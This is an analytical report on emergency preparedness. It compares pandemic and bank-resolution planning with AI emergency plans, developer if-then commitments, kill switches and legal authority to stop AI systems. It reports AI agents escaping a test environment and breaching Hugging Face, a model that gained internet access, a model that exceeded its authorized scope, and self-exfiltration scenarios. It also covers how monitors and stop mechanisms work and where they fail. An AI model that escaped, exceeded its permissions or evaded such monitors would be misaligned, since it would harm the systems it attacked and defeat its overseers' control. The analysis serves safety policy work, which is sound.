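It's hard to tell how much the playbook would have helped. Buying protective equipment in January might have made a significant difference. But most of the steps sent decisions to committees of the same officials who were reluctant to act, and those officials could have gone through every question in the document and still decided to wait.

### The plan for Credit Suisse

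Regulators call the handling of a failing bank *resolution*. The aim is to keep the bank's essential services running while its shareholders and some of its lenders bear the losses. Under the Swiss plan for Credit Suisse, shareholders would have lost their whole investment, and holders of *bail-in bonds* would have received new shares in exchange.

The Swiss plan for resolving Credit Suisse was much closer to a pre-authorized response than the pandemic playbook. In October 2022, customers withdrew as much as 12 to 15 billion Swiss francs a day from the bank. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes how FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, then prepared for resolution with its foreign counterparts. FINMA valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order and cut the time it needed to carry out a resolution to five days, down from between seven and ten. The plan was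 ready on Sunday 19 March 2023. Under it, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets.

That Sunday, the authorities instead backed a takeover by UBS, the other big Swiss bank.

| | Prepared plan | Merger with UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive CHF 3 billion in UBS shares |
| Bail-in bonds, CHF 57 billion | Become shares | Remain bonds |
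| Riskier bonds, CHF 16 billion | Written off | Written off |
| Central bank loans | CHF 100 billion facility, with a state guarantee | Up to CHF 250 billion, of which 100 billion with a state guarantee |
| State guarantee for losses on assets | Not part of the plan | Up to CHF 9 billion, after UBS bears the first 5 billion |

Swiss officials defended the merger as quicker and more certain to restore confidence. The finance ministry and the central bank feared that a resolution could set off a global financial crisis. For *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), the Expert Group on Banking Stability interviewed people from foreign authorities and private institutions, most of whom thought this risk considerably smaller. Still, the group considered the officials' pessimism justifiable, and nobody had tried such a resolution on a bank of this kind.

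The plan also had several weaknesses. FINMA formally owned it, but a bank in resolution needs large loans that only the central bank can provide, and the central bank had no duty to provide them. The Expert Group on Banking Stability calls this a de facto veto. The central bank did not threaten to withhold the loans in March 2023, so the veto may not have affected the outcome. But the group could not establish whether FINMA could have gone ahead if the other two authorities had disagreed.

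The government also had not arranged the money in advance. In 2016, the Financial Stability Board had recommended a state-backed lending facility for banks in resolution, and both FINMA and the central bank wanted one by 2018 at the latest. According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the government did not settle the main features of a bill until spring 2022, and parliament still had not passed it in December 2024. Either option therefore required an emergency decree that weekend, which removed one advantage of having a plan.

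Contact routes between regulators took months to set up. US investors held some of the bail-in bonds, so the new shares needed an exemption from US registration rules. The US securities regulator was invited to join the bank's international crisis group only in November 2022, and its commissioners then took some time to agree to the terms. By March, FINMA was reasonably confident of the exemption, but it could hardly have reached that point if the bank had collapsed in October.

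The authorities had prepared only one main form of resolution. Because the bank was so large and complex, they had not actively planned to sell all of it to a private buyer as part of a resolution. When UBS emerged as a buyer, they could complete the sale only outside the plan. The expert group suggests that a temporary "bridge" bank would have given FINMA time to consider such a sale.

The Swiss authorities may have been right not to use the plan. Markets calmed quickly, and the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) acknowledges that the authorities prevented a global financial crisis. FINMA would have ordered the resolution that Sunday if the merger talks had failed, so the plan at least gave the authorities a fallback, and probably a stronger position in the talks. Urban Angehrn, then head of FINMA, said that the plans gave the authorities options that had not existed ten years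 earlier (FINMA 2023). The Financial Stability Board also concluded that its framework was sound, though it was judging its own standard and had a reason to defend it.

The choice may have made the next plan harder to use. Some foreign supervisors are now less confident that Switzerland would carry out the equivalent plan for UBS, and investors may doubt it too. Kydland and Prescott described this credibility problem, which is more serious now because no large Swiss rival is left to buy UBS.

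Credit Suisse earned full marks for its resolution planning only months before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). The marks reflected whether a resolution could be carried out, and gave little indication of whether the authorities would choose one.

### Pandemic bonds that paid late

Leaders can't ignore a plan if the response is automatic. The World Bank took this approach after the Ebola outbreak of 2014, when donors were slow to provide money. In 2017 it issued $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met a list of published conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries.

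Investors earned 6.5% above a market interest rate on the safer $225 million and 11.1% above it on the rest, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. This works out at about $25 million a year, or nearly $70 million by the end of March 2020. Investors eventually lost $132.5 million, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), and other parts of the same program paid out another $63.3 million.

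China reported the outbreak of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019. The table divides the time until the money reached the poorest countries into four stages.

| Stage | Completed | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| The outbreak meets every condition | 31 March 2020 | 91 |
| An independent firm confirms this | 16 April | 16 |
| A steering body divides the money among 64 countries | 27 April | 11 |
| All the money has reached the countries | By 30 September | Up to 156 |

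The last condition to be met was the growth rate of cases, according to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*. Requiring several conditions at once protects investors from paying for an outbreak that soon fades, but it also delays the payout until an outbreak is well established. Eligible countries had reported 4,653 cases when the last condition was met and 35,195 by 24 April, as Artemis later noted. Reported cases were doubling about every eight days, so even the 27-day delay between the trigger and the allocation was harmful. A trigger based on reported cases will also be slow in countries that can't afford many tests.

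The automatic part of the response determined only whether to pay and how much. People still had to divide the money among the countries and get it to them. According to the World Bank (2020), the full $195.84 million had reached the countries by the end of September. Some of it arrived well before that, but settling each country's share and the payment arrangements in advance could have saved weeks. The payments were also small compared with the scale of the pandemic, averaging about $3 million per country. The bank closed the program in April 2021.

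A trigger based on a forecast can release money before the harm occurs. Suppose a relief fund can give $1 million to families along a river a few days before a flood. If the flood comes, failing to pay early costs the families $3 million more than paying. By the error test, the fund should pay whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. The threshold should probably be lower, because poor families can use the money even if there is no flood. Pandemics are harder to forecast than floods, but a fund could make a small first payment once there is evidence of sustained spread between people and keep the rest for later.

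### Plans for AI emergencies

Most published plans for AI emergencies resemble the US pandemic playbook more than the bonds. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, finds that developers' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response to a loss-of-control incident. Developers and governments also lack an agreed list of warning signs. The study recommends that developers write escalation protocols, prepare rapid containment measures and hold regular exercises. These recommendations are sensible, but they leave others to decide what the triggers are and who is responsible for each response.

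*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* goes further in the phases before an emergency. The paper compares its capability thresholds and planned safeguards to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Once an emergency begins, the paper's measures are options for someone to choose from. For example, a developer can withdraw access to a dangerous model, and companies that rent out computing power can cut off the hardware a runaway system needs. Developers can also usefully choose outside experts in advance to call on for help.

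The paper also describes deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents from January 2027, and a voluntary European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports may help a government warn other companies, but an agent that needs 40 minutes to copy a company's files will finish long before any of these deadlines.

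Gruetzemacher gives the most detailed account of which responses should be automatic. He sorts accidental incidents by how fast they move and by how deeply AI systems are embedded in infrastructure:

| | Loosely embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI systems set each other off, as in a stock market flash crash | Systems in several sectors reinforce each other's behavior without any of them intending it |
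| Slow | Oversight weakens, but people can easily regain full control | Over years, people lose the skills and institutions they would need to take back control |

For incidents in which an AI system works against people, he considers the system's capability instead of speed. This seems to be a weakness, because hostile systems can also be fast. His "self-exfiltration window", in which an escaped system still depends on computers that people can identify, is short by definition, yet he wants each step of the response approved separately. If the approvals take longer than the window, the plan fails the time test.

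The framework also leaves out detection and verification, so it describes responses in detail without triggers to set them off. Taking the three plans together, the steps differ considerably in how much people would have approved in advance:

| Step | Who acts | What still needs a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits and kill switches within one facility | Software | Nothing, once someone has set the thresholds |
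| Extra safeguards when a model reaches a tested capability | The developer | Whether the test result counts |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | The developer | Whether and when to do it |
| Cutting off rented computing power | The company that owns the hardware | Whether and when, and for which customers |
| Shutting down AI systems or networks across a country | The government | Nearly everything, even for accidents |
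| Shutting down power across a region | The highest political authority | Everything, with one possible exception |

Gruetzemacher describes circuit breakers as automatic, but his national and global examples are mostly powers and agreements that someone would have to invoke. Whether officials have the legal power to order such a shutdown is a separate question.

The possible exception in the last row is for a breakdown in communications. If nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure, he suggests that protocols may be needed for shutting it down without further orders. This resembles Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, with the added danger that an AI system could cut the telephone lines itself.

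Gruetzemacher's proposal for food, medicine and backup power may matter more than the choice of who signs. In the error test, these preparations lower C, the harm from a false trigger. If a hospital can run for a week without outside power or networks, officials can approve a shutdown on weaker evidence, and Gruetzemacher expects them to be more willing to do so.

### What rehearsal adds

An exercise can reveal that a telephone number is out of date, or that two people each believe the other is in charge. It can also confront people with an uncomfortable choice before they have to make it in a real crisis. The Center for Health Security's *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (2022) come from an exercise about a fictional pandemic, in which players had to advise the US president on whether to suspend air travel from Germany and Venezuela. They learned that 65% of the public favored a ban,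 that 40,000 people a week flew in from Germany, and that a ban would violate international health and trade agreements.

In a real outbreak, officials might spend days collecting and arguing about these facts. An exercise shows them which disputes they could settle beforehand, such as whether they would ever break the agreements. It doesn't prove that the players would decide better in a real pandemic, when actual travelers and companies would bear the consequences.

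Credit Suisse is somewhat better evidence, because a real crisis followed the preparation. The Financial Stability Board credits earlier planning and exercises with helping the authorities act quickly, especially across borders. The foreign supervisors involved were ready to support the resolution and confident that it could work. But there is no comparison case, and FINMA had five months of warning between the first large withdrawals and the last, so it's unclear how much of the speed came from practice.

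The preparation also did little to settle whether the Swiss authorities would choose the plan. An exercise that begins after someone has ordered the resolution tests only how people carry it out. The board now recommends that authorities also rehearse decision-making. For an AI emergency, the executive or minister who must approve a shutdown would take part in person, and the exercise would include a tempting alternative, such as a developer's promise to fix the problem by morning.

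Drills can also supply numbers for the time test. A company could trigger a harmless alarm without warning and measure how long it takes for someone with authority to answer. It would need many drills to learn much about reliability. If ten independent drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company would need 59 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 5%. It would also learn little about holiday weekends from drills held on weekday afternoons.

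*Frontier Safety Policies* recommends tabletop exercises that simulate past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember what went wrong. There have been few serious AI incidents, so a team that rehearses only past events will practice for a narrow range of situations. Organizers could vary the scenarios, for instance by making the first alarm false or the usual communication channel unavailable.

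An AI agent that can read the company's messages may also learn from the drills which alarms staff are slow to check and who answers when the on-call engineer does not. Organizers should therefore keep the results off any system the agent can reach.

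## Binding AI developers to if-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is an AI developer's promise to take a stated measure, such as adding safeguards or pausing training, if its system reaches a stated capability or risk level. Crisis playbooks are usually used after an emergency has begun. Developers have made if-then commitments to act earlier, when tests first show that a model could cause an emergency.

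A developer usually has weeks between a worrying test result and a release, so these promises rarely need to save minutes. They matter more because of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has spent a great deal on it and competitors may be close behind, so stopping looks less attractive than it did when the developer made the promise. OpenAI reached its own strictest threshold for the first time in the summer of 2026, which makes it possible to compare such a promise with what the developer did.

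### Threshold, evaluation and safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

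OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, each with a warning score chosen in advance. Experts may then examine the model in more depth. A 7% fall halts trading automatically, but a high score is only part of the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs before making a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, even though it would lose money from a pause.

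OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. The framework therefore largely lacked a rule for when development could resume. Under a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard, though a separate clause requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

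The framework also has an escape clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI checks its own reasons for using the clause, whereas the escape clause in Germany's budget rule requires a vote in parliament.

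### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a broader promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the policy required for them. Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

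The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. That's a serious argument, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. The difference by 2026 was that keeping the promise might become expensive fairly soon. A company that can rewrite its own promise is most likely to do so at that point, which is also when other people most need to rely on it.

Anthropic slowed down anyway, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would delay pre-training its next model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that this stage will start in January at the earliest. The company wanted more time for security and alignment, and chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's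 *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The delay will last at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research runs continue, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if security still falls short in January.

At the same time, Anthropic introduced a small if-then commitment. After it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better successors with less and less human involvement. A fixed number of days is easier to check than a judgment about safeguards, although Anthropic still decides which models count. But the wait ends on schedule regardless of what people have learned by then. Anthropic calls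 the commitment experimental, and Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company follow rules like these.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

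On 18 August, a significant number of these workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI had expected to finish an update before any model became Critical.

The further evaluation took until 1 September. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate work with experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed the model at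 the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), and initially restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when Astra reached the threshold. If that was on 6 August, the framework called for a halt to development until a Critical standard existed, but OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. If it was on 1 September, the safeguards were already in place, so no halt was needed. OpenAI can reasonably point to another clause, which requires extra safeguards during development for a model that is forecast to become Critical, and Astra did get those safeguards. Acting on a suspicion 26 days before the formal finding was also better than waiting for proof. But a developer that decides when its own model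 has reached the threshold can delay that finding until it is ready to announce the safeguards too. A stricter commitment would require the full halt as soon as the developer cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold.

It's also hard for outsiders to tell whether the safeguards were good enough, because the framework doesn't state what refusal rate would be sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests that used tricks to get around its restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and account checks are meant to catch the rest. In April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had found the framework better organized than its predecessor, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

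Other readers had expected the Critical level to require a much stronger response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, interpreted Critical in the first framework as a reason to stop training, ideally return to an earlier version, and delete the model if necessary. Under the second framework, OpenAI released a Critical model to the public within a month of first suspecting what it could do.

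### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of response

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part, tested whether OpenAI could respond to its own systems during an incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, whose security team and AI agents detect and stop the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
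| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |
| Immediately afterwards | OpenAI pauses research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| Following weeks | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the training pause |

Hugging Face's defense was partly automatic, since AI agents worked alongside its security staff. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it did not monitor every training and evaluation run that used tools. OpenAI's first pauses came about a week after the attack had ended, so they could only reduce the chance of another one.

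OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI also adopted a rule in August for the most serious alerts. If staff from the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In July, the alert and the review would together have taken about an hour out of a window of more than 30 hours, so people had enough time to decide but lacked a timely alarm.

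The replay probably overstates how well the new system works, because its designers already knew what had happened and the recorded agents could not react to being watched. A second incident, on 20 September, is better evidence. A model in training gained limited internet access, and the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. That's a good result, though a list of incidents the monitors caught can't show how many they missed.

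### What OpenAI promised and what it decided later

After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IThome's *OpenAI Discloses a Model Loss-of-Control Scare*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI Introduces Control Room, Which Stops an AI Model in 35 Seconds*. OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

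Most of these steps go beyond the framework. If OpenAI found evidence that its safeguards were not working, it had promised only to check the evidence and review the safeguards.

| Measure in 2026 | Promised beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Extra safeguards while developing Astra | Yes |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Partly; the promise was to halt development until a standard existed |
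| Two-week training pause after the July intrusion | No |
| Eleven-day halt in September and October | No |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly; the framework rules out release without sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient |

The decisions made afterwards were stricter than the promises, and seemingly more expensive. Kydland and Prescott's argument would suggest the opposite, but these cases are limited evidence against it because both incidents were embarrassing and the public was paying attention. A company under more pressure from a rival, or with an incident that nobody else had noticed, could decide differently without breaking a promise.

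OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes that developers share a series of capability thresholds and that each developer demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing one.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor the model. A shared number would make it harder for a company to redefine its threshold when a model approaches it. But perplexity measures general ability, so a model with an ordinary score could still be unusually good at cyberattacks. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will require some judgment.

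Critics doubt that OpenAI will keep even its newer promises. In September, chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets only the access OpenAI considers necessary for that evaluator's assessment. Apollo Research, one of the evaluators, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

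California has sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are accusations in a new lawsuit, but if a court accepted the figure of 80, the two incidents that led to pauses would be a small fraction of those that might have justified one.

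On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The eventual aim is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because an AI model is harder to analyze than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

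### Automatic halts for AI agents

A commitment to pause is worth little if nobody can stop the system quickly. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In the incidents where an AI agent could have been stopped but wasn't, people usually lacked the technical means to stop it rather than the legal authority.

OpenAI already uses one such means in its research, a system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitor or a person triggers a stop, Control Room rejects the job's further requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. All jobs share the software that makes this check, so researchers don't have to remember to add a stop to each new experiment. If Control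 Room fails, every job stops. That's a reasonable default for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time, but it would be dangerous if a hospital depended on the model.

Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and it may not stop a program the agent has started on another machine. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) try to automate the repair as well. A developer writes rules in a fixed format, mostly in ordinary English. Each rule names a tool, a condition to check after the agent has used it, and a remedy. For example, after the agent runs code, a rule might check whether a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder and, if so, have the agent delete the copy. The agent then abandons its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

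Xiao and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5 model in three settings: writing and running code, doing chores in a simulated home, and using a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing collections and excluded those in which the agent refused or caused no harm. The totals below combine their results by category.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Harmful incidents | Detected | Repaired |
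|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 that allowed a repair |
| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) |

The detection rates are high, but nearly four-fifths of the coding incidents were of kinds the researchers treated as beyond repair. For example, once an agent has posted a confidential file online, nobody can reliably take it back. AIR checks each step only after the agent has completed it, so in these cases it can only prevent a repeat. On average, detecting an incident took about 7 to 12 seconds, and remedying it took another 11 to 26.

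The researchers also knew the test categories when they wrote the rules, so the results overstate how well the rules would work against unfamiliar harms. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for coding and 89% for the browser. Some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a file that no longer existed.

A more basic limitation is that the agent runs the checks on itself. This may work for an agent that makes mistakes, but one trying to hide an incident could report that nothing was wrong. The experiments did not include such an agent.

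The rate of false triggers is also uncertain. AIR raised none in 85 safe tasks, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. At that upper rate, a company running 10,000 safe tasks a day would have about 350 needless interruptions daily. The checks also made safe tasks take at least 40% longer.

AIR deals with one agent at a time, but trouble among many agents can come from how they react to each other. For this case, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers in a controlled online market where agents trade services. Monitors would look for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking over the computing power, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The market could first charge more for each transaction or limit how many requests the fastest agents can make. If that failed, it could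 pause all non-essential activity until the cause had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

A small charge on each transaction can be enough to end a chain reaction. Suppose each transaction prompts other agents to make 1.2 more on average. A hundred transactions then become about 3,800 after 20 rounds. If the charge reduces the average to 0.9, they shrink to about 12 over the same period. A limit on requests may only slow the chain, because agents can wait their turn and then continue it, but this would still give people time to investigate.

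Tomašev and colleagues only propose this design. They did not build the market or choose any thresholds, and they report no experiment. Agents that foresaw a limit might rush to act before it took effect, as investors do near a trading halt. Keeping the details of the monitoring secret from the agents, as the researchers propose, could help until the agents had triggered the limits a few times. The market's operator would also need a record of every subtask an agent had passed to others, since stopping the first agent would leave the rest running. Rival AI systems with different owners would probably interact outside any such market, where no single operator could slow them all.

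## Giving officials the power to stop an AI system

A developer can stop its own models, but it cannot stop a rival's models or a copy that a customer runs on rented computers. A government could order all of them to stop if the law allowed it. In June 2026, US law gave officials no such power, so they used export controls to restrict two AI models. Members of Congress have since proposed a dedicated power. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

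### What the law has to settle

A law that lets the government shut down a dangerous AI system has to specify who may give the order, on what evidence, and what the order may cover. It also has to specify how long the order lasts, who reviews it, and when the system may start again. Without these details, several agencies might each wait for another to act in an emergency, and the company could dispute that its system was dangerous. Nobody would know whether an order covered the model, one customer's account or a whole data center, and the order might stay in force for years.

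Choosing what to stop is difficult because an AI agent usually depends on several companies. Perez points out that the program directing the agent and the model it uses ordinarily run on different firms' servers. He lists six places where someone could interrupt such a system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists possible responses in escalating order, from monitoring the system to cutting off its electricity. The table draws on both sources.

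| Layer | Who can act | Why the stop may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company running it | Instructions already issued may still take effect, and copies may run elsewhere |
| Accounts and passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The agent may hold others that nobody knows about |
| Connections to tools | The company using the agent | The agent may retry or find another tool |
| Network | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed route is enough |
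| Data center | Its operator | The operator may refuse or be unreachable |
| Power | The utility or grid operator | Backup generators keep the computers running |

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article for a Georgetown University research center, explains that the right layer at which to intervene depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, its operator can block that person's access with little effect on other customers. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader measures that different companies would have to coordinate.

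Before giving an order, an official would need to know where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Officials can compile a list of owners and phone numbers months ahead, but they can look for the origin only once an incident has begun. Even OpenAI took days to establish the origin of an incident involving its own agents in July.

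### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

Three days later, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

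The government cited national-security authorities but has not published the directive or stated its precise legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier recognized the risks of advanced AI but did not specify who could halt a model. It expressly did not authorize mandatory approval before release.

Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. The government said it was concerned about a demonstrated way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which would work equally well for American and foreign users. The order as written was therefore too narrow to address the danger, yet its practical effect was to cut off access to the models for many people it was not aimed at.

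Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the risk, but the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a false trigger.

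Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. The company had had an hour and a half to stop. Restarting took much longer than stopping, as it did with the escalator, but on a much larger scale.

The case provides little evidence about a real loss of control, because Anthropic ran the models itself and cooperated, and neither model was trying to stay online. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under protest, even though the request rested only on voluntary agreements. Such informal pressure may be enough with a company that wants good relations with the government, but it doesn't help if the company refuses or has lost control of the system.

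### What stopped past AI incidents

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near-harms. Each model worked without access to the other's answers. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing interrupted the system.

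A stop had to interrupt harm or a deployment still under way. A shopping mall that put its security robots away some days after one had run into a child did not count. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
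| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Officials and courts therefore ordered 99 stops, three times as many as built-in switches triggered. Many of those orders concerned slow harms, though. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted a facial-recognition system in the São Paulo metro.

In 340 of the incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, someone would first have had to build the technology or create the legal authority to stop it. Perez found that legal authority was missing in 506 of these. That count depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes and other fabricated content, so it is a weaker argument for giving officials more power than it first appears. He treated fabricated content as a legal gap, although no technology can reliably screen it before publication either.

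For agents, the missing part was usually the technology, but that finding rests on 30 cases out of only 35. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so the data are weak evidence of what officials would need to stop a fast software agent. The legal power to stop one would probably achieve little unless someone had also built a way to do it.

The figures are also uncertain for other reasons. The two models agreed in 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five. The database is also unlikely to include stops that quietly prevented harm, so people probably stop faulty AI systems more often than these figures suggest.

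Only two of the incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed.

### Existing laws

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. His selection covers the main instruments but is probably not complete. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. California's requirement, for example, applies when a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

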